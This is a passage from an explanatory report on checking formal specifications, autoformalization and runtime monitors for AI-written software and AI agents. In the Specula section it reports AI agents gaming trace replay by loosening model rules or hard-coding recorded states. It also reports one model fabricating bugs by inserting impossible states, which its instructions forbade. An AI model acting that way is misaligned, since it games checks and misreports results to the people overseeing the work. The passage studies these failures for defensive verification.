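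The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading models reached 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, often failing on problems for which they could write correct code. These results are from spring 2026 and newer models probably do better, but the findings about testing are likely to last longer. Adding more varied tests steadily lowered the measured success rate, and the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed, so even 77.8 per cent may be too high.

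Another AI model can check the specification, but it can miss faults. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, AI judges missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught. In Feng and colleagues' study, an AI judge accepted seven faulty specifications, two of which random testing caught. The agents in the CLEVER audit did much better, probably because they had to attempt a proof instead of giving an opinion. Anyone who uses an AI reviewer should therefore ask it for a specific case that the specification gets wrong, which a program or a person can then check.

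Every one of these tests depends on somebody knowing the right answer. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term for expressing what users want as explicit, checkable formal specifications, and considers the gap between intent and code the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. In encouraging early results, interactive tools made developers more accurate on benchmark problems, and automated measures rated the quality of specifications at least as well as experts did. However, matching experts is a modest standard, because half of CLEVER's references were flawed even though people had prepared them carefully. Lahiri's open problems include developing automated measures for validating specifications and working out which questions are worth asking the user.

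Examples make it easier to ask users whether a specification is right. A nurse at the clinic cannot be expected to read Lean, but can see that `[2, 1, 1]` should not become `[]`. Feng and colleagues keep their test cases with the specification partly so that users can see what it accepts without reading the formulas.

### Names that the function does not move

Suppose the clinic has now repaired its specification and run every check. The proof uses only standard axioms, the precondition can hold, and the postcondition accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. The software goes into use on a table with two columns:

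| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ali | 3 | 1 |
| Bea | 1 | 2 |
| Cem | 2 | 3 |

The function sorted the scores but left the names where they were. Ali, the least urgent patient, now goes first, and Bea, the most urgent, has to wait. The output is in order and is a permutation of the input, so the theorem is true.

None of the checks could have found this, because the specification is about lists of numbers. A random generator produces more lists of numbers, and a mutation changes a condition on them. The sanity checker warns about parts of the output that the postconditions don't constrain, but the names are not part of the output. The Wi-Fi handshake proof had a similar gap, because its model had no step for installing a key.

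A missing variable is most likely to be noticed when people write examples from their own work before they see the formulas. For example, a nurse who copies three patients' entries from the waiting list will include their names, and whoever turns the examples into tests will find that the specification has no variable for names.

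## Checking that the formal statement means what the words meant

The clinic wanted its patients in order of urgency, but the specification required only their scores to be in order, because "patients" had been translated into a list of numbers. AI models now do much of this translation from ordinary language into a formal language, which is called *autoformalization* when a model does it. A *faithful translation* is a formal statement that means the same as the original.

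Lean refuses to compile a statement that breaks its grammar or mixes incompatible types, such as one that adds a name to a number. This catches many slips, but a statement can compile and still mean something else. Suppose a company has this requirement for an AI agent that makes payments:

> If the monitor raises an alarm, the agent loses access to the payment system within 60 seconds.

With time in whole seconds since the agent started, an AI model might translate this as

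off ≤ alarm + 60

where `alarm` is the time of the alarm and `off` is the least *t* at which the agent has no access. Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers, `sInf`, returns 0 if the set is empty. So if the agent never loses access, `off` is 0 and the inequality holds. The formula compiles and reads much like the sentence, but it accepts a system that never cuts the agent off.

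### A false step that becomes provable

Some AI translators turn false statements into true ones. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts from the premise 3^x = 5. If *x* is a real number, this has a solution, about 1.465, and it implies, for example, that 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. The team took a correct step containing the number 45 and made it false by changing the 45 to 51.

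A translation model called Kimina made *x* a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The false step therefore has a vacuous proof, and Lean would accept 52 as well as 51.

Some researchers want to check the reasoning of language models by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. A translator that corrects mistakes as it translates has a serious fault for this purpose, because it would hide the incorrect steps they are looking for.

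To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 AI-written mathematics solutions that human experts had found free of errors, and split them into 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step to make it false. A panel of AI judges considered 97.8 per cent of the changes effective, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts on 95.9 per cent of a sample. Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and an AI prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. A translator has introduced an error if the prover refutes its translation of a correct step, and has silently corrected one if the prover proves its translation of a false step.

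| System | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel | Trained for translation | Most silent corrections on the three harder of four problem sets, but best overall of the four specialised systems because it rarely failed in other ways |
| StepFun | Trained for translation | Second overall among the specialised systems |
| Kimina, Herald | Trained for translation | Clearly behind the other two overall, with Herald most often failing to produce valid Lean |
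| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | More faithful than Goedel on every problem set, mainly because they corrected fewer errors |
| GPT 5.2, Qwen Plus | General-purpose | Fewer silent corrections than the specialised systems |

The specialised systems that were better at translating correct steps were also more likely to correct false ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training the systems to produce Lean statements that have a proof. The general-purpose models are also much larger than the specialised ones, so comparing the two groups does not show how much of the difference comes from training.

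The team repeated the test of the specialised systems with changes made by fixed rules instead of by GPT-5.2. Goedel's share of provable translations rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems, which the team attributes to cruder errors being easier to correct. Part of the rise may also occur because the rules sometimes leave a step true, for instance by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", in which case a provable translation is not an error.

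The method can only establish a minimum rate of unfaithfulness, because a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The method also doesn't apply directly to a requirement like the 60-second rule, which is true of some systems and false of others. For a requirement, the equivalent of a silent correction is a formula that a faulty system satisfies.

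Requiring a translation to compile in Lean can also lead a system to correct mistakes silently. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time and revises each translation until it compiles. A student who forgets to transpose a matrix may multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean cannot compile that product, so the system fixed the student's mistake in order to continue. Errors of this kind accounted for 12 unfaithful translations. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 per cent) to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19 per cent).

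### How many compiling statements are unfaithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often formal translations compile without being faithful to the original, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's mathematical library, request a draft from a specialised model and test its statements in Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

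The agent's translations compiled for 198 statements (87.2 per cent), and the judges accepted 131 (57.7 per cent). Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and by majority vote found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. So at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled (54 of 198) were unfaithful. The true figure is probably a little higher, because an expert checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found three unfaithful.

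One of the 54 concerns a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The statement applies only to matrices that have inverses. The agent's Lean version looks the same but omits that condition. Lean defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10. The other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

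Access to Lean's error messages increased the number of faithful translations the agent produced, but also the number that compiled without being faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A long repair process is a warning sign, because when the agent could see error messages, the judges accepted 82.9 per cent of its results after one or two steps but only 11.5 per cent after 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so this does not prove that the repairs themselves cause the failures.

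Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements in one attempt without tools. About 95 per cent of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of the statements for each. It rejected 54 compiling translations by the two models together, but a review by two other AI systems classified only 4 of these as translation errors. (Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it partly judged its own work.)

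The small share of real errors among the rejections is expected from a fallible judge. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and misses 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of the rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are unfaithful, that share falls to 8 per cent, and reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms.

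Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newer models, so those models' overall error rate is unknown. Even a low rate matters for a long specification. If each formula has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a specification with 50 formulas has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. The textbooks are also public, so their statements may have been in the models' training data, while a company's own safety requirements would not be.

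### The written and the formal proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company published a paper for human readers and Lean files that it said formalized the paper's results.

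Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found places where they differ. One is a lemma about a function *F* of two variables that repeats periodically. Let *N* be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let *N*⁻¹*F* be the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is *F*. The lemma limits how large *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives can get, given a limit on *F* and its derivatives:

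- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ C × ‖F‖_(m+4)
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ K × ‖F‖_(m+5)

Here ‖·‖_m is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches, and *C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. The paper's bound requires four more derivatives of *F* than it controls in the result, and the Lean bound requires five more. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the types of the two statements.

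The bounds differ because the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments. Both break the function into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, and add up the contributions. The terms in the paper's sum have size 1/(1+|k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power instead. Both sums are finite, so the paper's step looks sound, but the Lean proof does not confirm that step.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound involves one measure of the flow's velocity, and the Lean bound also involves the velocity's gradient. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

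Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the Lean check does not establish that OpenAI's written proof is right, and they expressly make no claim about whether it is. The theorem doesn't need the paper's stronger bound, since the Lean proof reached the same conclusion without it. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere has to check the written argument.

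A smaller example shows that a formal proof can be valid even when the written proof it is meant to translate is wrong. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The fact that this proof passes Lean's checks is therefore no evidence that the written proof is correct.

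Bastounis and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they say that the process may offer no confidence in the original argument. A formal proof that closely follows the written one for most of its length makes a serious error in the written one less likely, though it cannot rule one out. It is unclear how closely OpenAI's two proofs agree overall. The two mismatches took careful manual checking to confirm, and Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more.

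For a safety claim, whether the formal proof follows the same steps as the written one usually matters less than whether it proves the same statement. The company with the payment agent needs to know that the agent will lose access in time, and any valid proof of the right theorem will do. The steps matter if engineers rely on an intermediate result. For example, they might switch to a slower component because it is fast enough according to a lemma in the design document, when the version of the lemma checked in Lean holds only under stronger assumptions.

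In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine ten earlier OpenAI results and distinguish between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement the company advertises. What the Navier–Stokes result achieves is also disputed. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the result seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole in the rules. People can disagree about whether a theorem is the one they wanted even when it is true and correctly translated.

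### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result about the limits of translation. Imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the least natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if *r* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such least number, and *r* is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark then has no faithful translation, and that a translator should refuse it.

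If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every *n* has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so *r* does not exist. An AI model could still define *n* with `sInf`, the function in the 60-second formula. Lean would then set *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and the remark would become 4 = 4.

The theorem is that, for nine or more unknowns, no program can determine for every polynomial whether *n* exists. This holds even if the program can look up whether any given program ever stops (an oracle for the halting problem). Bastounis and colleagues construct harder and harder versions, without limit, by adding layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. They summarise this by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of a standard scale of difficulty.

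The result applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", or to the task of getting a particular specification right. The halting problem is similar, in that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but Claude still proved that 239 particular programs always exit normally.

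The example also depends on how one translates a phrase such as "the least number". A translator could write "there is a least such *n*, and the equation for *r* holds". This formula is meaningful even if *n* doesn't exist, in which case it is false, so the translator can leave it to the prover to determine whether *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues might reply that the textbook presupposed *n* rather than asserted that it exists. For a safety requirement, asserting existence is the better choice, because "there is a moment at which the agent loses access, and it comes within 60 seconds of the alarm" is false of a system that never cuts the agent off.

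Phrases such as "the first", "the last", "the highest" and "the average" make sense only if there is at least one item to pick from or average. Anyone reviewing a specification should check what the formula gives when there are none.

### Translating back into words

One way to check a translation is to have a second AI model turn the formula back into ordinary language, then compare the result with the original. The second model must not see the original, because it could then simply repeat it. *New open tool*, by fernanda, describes claimcheck, a small program that does this for code that an AI model has written and proved correct. It uses language models to put the proved lemmas into English and flags any that seem to differ from the requirement.

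For the payment agent, the second model might write: "The first time the agent has no access is at most 60 seconds after the alarm." An attentive reader will notice that the agent could also lose access before the alarm. If it briefly lost its connection five seconds after starting, `off` is 5, and the formula holds for every later alarm whatever the system does. But a reader can't tell from the sentence that `off` is 0 when the agent never loses access, because the second model, like the first, has treated `sInf` as "the first time". It would help to ask the second model to describe the unusual cases as well.

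The translation back into ordinary language can also be wrong. Of the 40 unfaithful steps in *LeanSide*, three had errors in both directions, and one had a correct formula but a wrong translation back. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody still has to judge whether the two sentences mean the same thing. This is true, but both sentences are now in ordinary language, so a payments manager who cannot read Lean can help judge.

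When the sentences differ, the team also has to find out which translation went wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) presents a method that traces the mismatch to one step of the process and repairs only that step. A completely new translation could introduce errors into parts that were already right.

### Proving two translations equivalent

A stricter method is to have several models translate the requirement separately and then try to prove that their formulas are equivalent. The audit of the CLEVER benchmark used this method to find its flawed specifications. Suppose a second model translates the 60-second rule as

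for some *t* with alarm ≤ *t* ≤ alarm + 60, the agent has no access at *t*

If this formula holds, so does the first one, because the earliest moment without access cannot be later than *t*. The reverse fails, because in a run where the agent always has access, the first formula is true and the second is false. A prover that finds this run gives the team a concrete case to decide, and nobody who sees it will prefer the first formula.

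A proof of equivalence is much stronger evidence of agreement than an AI judge's opinion. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 gave different grades to nine pairs of translations that Lean then proved equivalent. In one case, it gave essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2.

Failing to find a proof that two translations are equivalent is much weaker evidence than finding one. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations of the same statements, all of which their judges had accepted. Automated search proved equivalence for all 46 pairs that differed only superficially and for 67 of the 137 that were written in substantially different ways. It could not settle the other 70, many of which may well be equivalent too.

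The same uncertainty affects studies that compare a translation with a reference written in advance. In *AIProver* (2026), Claude Opus 5 translated 18,747 statements based on Lean's mathematical library, and 16,570 of the translations compiled. Of these, a formal check proved 75 per cent equivalent to the reference statement, while an AI judge accepted 83 per cent. The true share could lie between the two figures or outside them, because the formal check can miss equivalent statements and the judge can wrongly accept or reject a translation.

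Translators can also agree because they make the same mistake in translating an ambiguous sentence. The second formula for the payment agent requires only one moment without access. An agent that loses its connection for a second and then resumes making payments satisfies it. If a third model also translated "loses access" as a single moment without access, Lean would prove the second and third formulas equivalent, and the mistake would remain.

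Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, but they warn against treating this as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors. It is therefore worth asking one translator to look for a second plausible reading of the requirement. If it finds one, the people who wrote the requirement should choose between the two readings and reword the requirement.

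### What experts can catch, and what they miss

People who know the subject are most useful for checking definitions. Every formula about the payment agent uses a condition for having access, which the models may define as holding a valid login. A payments manager would ask what happens to a transfer the agent scheduled before losing the login. If the bank still sends it, money can leave the account an hour after the alarm even though every formula about access holds. The translators would have no reason to disagree about the definition.

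*MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier tests of faithfulness covered easier mathematics and did not measure whether definitions matched. Definitions matter because an error in one affects every theorem that uses it.

Experts can find problems that AI checks have missed. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models had done most of the checks that the translations were faithful. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, mathematicians who use Lean then examined the translations. Meta had reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book were formalized, but a reader named Jack McCarthy could not find any of these without a fatal error.

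Close human supervision takes a lot of time. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, describe a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a trained model will do on new data. People planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and Claude wrote the Lean. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It also revealed assumptions that textbooks leave unstated, including one in the statement of an inequality about entropy. The written version requires a function with a continuous derivative and one finite average. The Lean version also requires a certain integral in the definition of entropy to be finite, probably because Lean assigns the value 0 to an integral that does not exist. An expert comparing the two versions can decide whether the extra condition is harmless for the intended use.

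Experts also disagree and make mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 per cent of translations. A majority of reviewers also accepted two faulty translations whose errors Lean later confirmed. One omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement was false. Reviewers should therefore be able to test a suspicious formula in Lean as well as read it.

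They also need to see the original text. An early reviewer of one of the ten OpenAI results examined by Sienicki and Sienicki objected to a formula about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned failure into success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after seeing the typeset page. Copying a company's requirements from a scanned contract or a spreadsheet can introduce similar errors.

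A reviewer who judges a whole formula at once can easily overlook part of it. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) propose matching each phrase of the original with the part of the formula that expresses it, and judging each match separately under stated assumptions. Catala, a programming language for legislation, allows a similar comparison between a law and its code. For the payment agent, the reviewer would have to find the part of the formula that corresponds to "loses", and would see that it doesn't stop the agent from regaining access a second later.

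## Checking the model against the running system and its surroundings

Suppose the company with the payment agent has settled on the right formula: within 60 seconds of an alarm, the agent loses access to the payment system and does not get it back. The company has a proof that the formula holds for a model of its software in which cancelling the agent's login takes effect at once. In the real code, the payment service checks a login only every five minutes, so the agent can keep making payments after its login is cancelled. The model also assumes that the bank acts on a cancellation within 30 seconds, but on the last day of the month the bank takes three minutes.

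These two mistakes require different evidence. The company can read, translate and repeatedly run its own code. It cannot read the bank's code or test month-end conditions in advance, so it has to measure what the bank does and prepare for a bad result.

### Getting a model out of the code

When an AI model reads a program and writes a formal model of it, the formal model is an interpretation. Tolmach and Klaus point out that it can omit the code that handles an error, and the proofs will still succeed. For claims about an actual program, they recommend mechanical translation, which applies a fixed rule to each construct of the programming language, such as an assignment or a loop. If every rule is correct, every translation is too. A mistake in a rule can affect the translations of many programs, but correcting the rule fixes them all. A mechanical translation of the payment service would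 include the five-minute memory because it is in the code, but it would also include everything else in the code, which can make the model too large to prove much about.

Differential fuzzing takes less effort and works for any model a computer can run. It feeds the same random inputs to the model and the program and compares the results. For the payment service, one input might be a login at 0 seconds, an alarm at 10 and a payment at 80. The model rejects the payment but the program makes it, which reveals the memory. A generator that always left an hour between events would never find it.

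### Replaying recorded traces

Many useful models deliberately leave out detail, so they don't correspond to the code line by line. They can instead be checked for *conformance*, meaning agreement between the model's behaviour and the recorded behaviour of the real system. Programmers add logging to the code, run it, and split the log into steps, each recording the state before, the action and the state after. For each step, a model checker tests whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

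*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this test. An AI model receives the source code of one of eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to 5,360 lines of leader-election code, and writes a model of it in TLA+. *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, a later SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, reports that leading AI models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on the properties that each system should satisfy. When the developers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps its copies consistent using a protocol called Raft, Claude produced a model that compiled and ran but was more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

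A model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had two errors. Real servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and each server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The model kept the old votes too, so a server that changed its vote appeared twice. The model also rejected any message from a later election round, whereas a real server moves to that round and then processes the message.

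Extra behaviour in a model can make a safety proof fail needlessly, but missing behaviour is dangerous because the proof does not cover it. Both ZooKeeper mistakes leave out real behaviour. The model has no state in which only the vote has changed, and no step for a message from a later round.

Replay can find behaviour missing from the model only if that behaviour occurs in the log. In one of the team's runs, the log did not contain a particular lock operation, so the model's version of that operation went untested. A conformance report should therefore state how many steps were replayed for each action. Failures and recoveries are likely to have the fewest.

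Newer tools do far better than 46 per cent. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that write a TLA+ model, replay traces against it and repair it until the traces fit. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the agents scored 100 per cent on conformance for five systems. A plain coding agent using the same AI model scored 70 per cent, or 75 per cent with standard TLA+ tools.

However, agents can cheat when they repair a model to fit its traces. They loosened the model's rules or wrote the recorded state changes directly into it. A model that lets a server vote for any candidate will replay every recorded election, because replay tests only whether the model allows what was recorded. Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against the protocol's known properties. In a model of the database Kudu, an agent had made a server overwrite the end of its log with whatever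 arrived. The traces replayed, but the model checker found a run in which a delayed message erased an entry that the servers had already agreed on.

Cheng and colleagues used the tool on 48 systems and found 249 bugs. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours. They do not claim that the models are guaranteed to match the code. Over 99 per cent of the properties the tool generated were safety properties, so the results give little evidence about whether those systems recover from a fault. With a weaker AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool "reproduced" six false bugs by inserting impossible states into the running system, which its instructions forbade.

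### The restaurant till and its emulator

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (July 2026), Dubray, a restaurant owner, applies these methods to the payment system of a Thai café in Kirkland, Washington. The till, the card terminal and the payment processor, Finix, must have the same record of whether a customer has paid. The till cannot communicate with the terminal directly, so it queries Finix for the state of the payment every two seconds.

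A model of the till's core logic matched all 101 recorded steps. A second model covered the till's surroundings (Finix, the network, the staff and the customers), but the recordings did not capture enough of these to check it by replay. Dubray instead tied each part of that model to lines of the source code and reproduced three of its predictions by running the software. The audit found seven gaps, all in how the till handled failures in its surroundings.

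The most serious gap occurs when a staff member cancels a sale while the request to create the charge is still on its way to Finix. The till finds no charge to cancel and marks the sale as cancelled. The charge is then created, and when the customer taps a card, Finix takes the money. The till has no record that a later check could use to find the payment. In another gap, the till accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked it as paid.

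These runs used an emulator, a program that imitates Finix, written by the same author and with the same AI assistance as the till. If the till sends the same charge twice, Finix returns an error that identifies the existing charge. The till's code looked for the identifier in the field where the emulator put it, but Finix's own test service puts it in a different place. A single experiment on that service showed that the till's recovery procedure for duplicate charges could never run. Replaying more traces from the emulator would not have revealed this, because the code and the emulator contained the same misreading.

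Another problem surfaced only because the owner was involved. An early draft of the repair refunded partial payments automatically. The till does not check which employees may issue refunds, so this would have let every employee issue them. The owner's rule about who may issue refunds was in neither the code nor the formal model, so comparing the two could not have revealed it. The final version leaves refunds to a person with access to Finix's website.

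Claude models wrote the till's software, built the reference models and carried out the audit. Dubray acknowledges this circularity. The study is good evidence that the method finds real faults, but only weak evidence about how many it misses.

It also shows that a low conformance score can result from a flaw in the test. Claude Haiku 4.5's TLA+ models of the till passed 79.6 per cent of all steps, but 97.1 per cent of the steps that the test could check. In most of the steps it could not check, the till correctly did nothing. The replay required a step that changes nothing, but the models had no step at all for these cases, which is a normal way to write TLA+.

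### Specifications that judge test results

A specification can be useful in testing long before anyone attempts a proof. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue for specifications that are "executable as a test oracle", meaning that a program can use them to check whether an observed behaviour is allowed. For the payment agent, this could be a short function that reads a log and returns false if the agent made a payment more than 60 seconds after an alarm. The company can write it in the same programming language as its other software.

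Because the function can check any log, a generator can produce thousands of tests without anybody writing down the expected results. Without its deadline, the rule would require only that the agent "eventually" lose access, and no finite log could violate it.

When the function and the software disagree, either could be wrong. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod see this as an advantage because it forces people to settle what they meant. Their examples include the compiler GCC, where one part takes into account how a program obtained a memory address and another treats addresses as plain integers. They recommend using tests to improve the code and the specification together, and attempting a proof where the extra assurance justifies the effort. Testing first makes sense even now that proofs take little effort, because a failed test gives the team a specific case to examine. The team can also keep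 using the function to check logs after the software is in use.

### Braking on a wet road

A proof about a system's physical surroundings must be checked against more than code. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file that contains a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) presents a method that derives checks from a verified model and runs them alongside the real system. Its example is a water tank, but the same steps apply to a car.

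Take the car from the example of a backup controller, now travelling at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry. Every half second, its controller either keeps the speed constant or brakes fully. The world model assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s². The proof shows that the car never hits the lorry, provided that the controller keeps its speed only when the gap is at least

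v²/10 + v/2

At speed *v*, the first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance the car covers before the next decision. Here they come to 40 and 10 metres, which gives the same 50 metres as before. ModelPlex turns this model into three monitors:

1. The controller monitor checks each command before the car obeys it. If the controller wants to keep its speed with 45 metres left, the monitor discards the command and the car brakes.
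2. The model monitor compares successive measurements. Half a second of full braking should reduce the speed by at least 2.5 m/s. If it falls by only 1.5, the car is slowing at 3 m/s², the assumption is false, and the monitor raises an alarm.
3. The prediction monitor checks whether the command would keep the car safe until the next decision even if the car departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

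ModelPlex derives its checks by proof, so nobody has to guess what to compare. If any check fails, a fallback controller takes over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, for a model of self-driving cars, that if two measured states pass the model monitor, the model has a run that leads from the first to the second, so the safety proof covers the second state too.

A correct alarm can still come too late. Suppose the road is wet, so the car slows at only 3 m/s², and compare two moments at which it might start to brake:

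| | Braking starts 40 m away | Braking starts 100 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the alarm, half a second later | 18.5 m/s | 18.5 m/s |
| Distance left at the alarm | 30.4 m | 90.4 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 57.0 m | 57.0 m |
| Result | Hits the lorry at about 45 km/h | Stops with 33 m to spare |

In the first case the only fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. Simpler monitors also raise the alarm too late to help. One that checks whether the car has hit anything raises it after the crash. One that checks whether the gap is still at least *v*²/10 raises it when that condition fails, and by then the proof no longer applies.

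An engineer can widen the margin by assuming a deceleration of 3 m/s², so the controller must brake when the gap falls below about 77 metres. This covers a wet road but not black ice. Mitsch and Platzer state that no monitor can guarantee safety unless there is a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Beyond that limit, an alarm only starts the best available response. The engineer can also have the car test its brakes while there is plenty of room. But braking hard in traffic is dangerous, so the car might have to estimate grip from the temperature or wheel slip, and that estimate is a further environment assumption.

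Measurement errors complicate the monitor too. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.2 m/s, a drop of 2.5 m/s can show up as 2.1, so the monitor has to accept 2.1 to avoid repeated false alarms. A car slowing at 4.3 m/s² could then pass every check, although it needs 46.5 metres to stop instead of 40. The safety proof has to allow for the longer stopping distance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) covers monitors for systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

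Checks on the code and on the world can work together. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proof from the model to the controller's executable code, leaving the physical environment to be checked at run time. They tried this approach on ordinary robots.

### Monitoring banks and caseworkers

The company can also monitor assumptions about institutions, though with coarser measurements. It could raise a test alarm every morning and time how long the bank takes to refuse a one-cent payment. If the refusal takes more than 30 seconds, the fallback might be to hold the agent's payments until a person releases them. A morning test would miss a delay that starts in the afternoon, so the company should also time every real cancellation. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, an attempt to reach an outside address would have shown whether the test environment was isolated.

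The calculation for the benefits agency assumed that a caseworker needs 20 minutes to review a file. If five caseworkers clear 1,000 files in a 480-minute day, they spend 2.4 minutes on each, and the agency knows by that evening that most files went unread. The share of wrong decisions takes longer to measure because somebody has to re-examine a sample. Successful appeals come later still, after households have already gone without the money. The agency should therefore base its alarm on review time, which it can measure before most of the harm happens, and use the slower figures to check the threshold.

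### Specifying a car that cannot define "pedestrian"

A monitor can compare two speeds because speed has an agreed definition. But an emergency braking system may also rely on a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of 600,000 pixels show a pedestrian. The formula would have to include a person in a wheelchair or a carnival costume but exclude a figure on a poster. In practice, the specification is often a collection of labelled images, which doesn't define the correct label for any other image.

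Engineers can avoid much of this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the network. They require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object in its path, then work out what the network must do to make that possible. In the lorry example, the network must report any solid object in the lane, whatever it is, before the gap falls to 50 metres. Tests can then vary things that matter on a road, such as the time of day or the colour of a coat, instead of changing pixels at random. The limit on the purchasing agent's unconfirmed payments similarly avoided the need to define a fraudulent supplier.

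The safe distance still depends on what the object is, because a parked lorry stays where it is but a child may run into the road. The proof could assume that everything at the roadside may move like a running child, but then the car would have to drive very slowly past every lamp-post. It could instead rely on the network's label, but then the network's error rate becomes an environment assumption. A monitor that relied on the same network would share its errors. A laser sensor that measures distance directly can detect some of the objects the camera missed, though heavy fog may affect both.

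### When a model goes out of date

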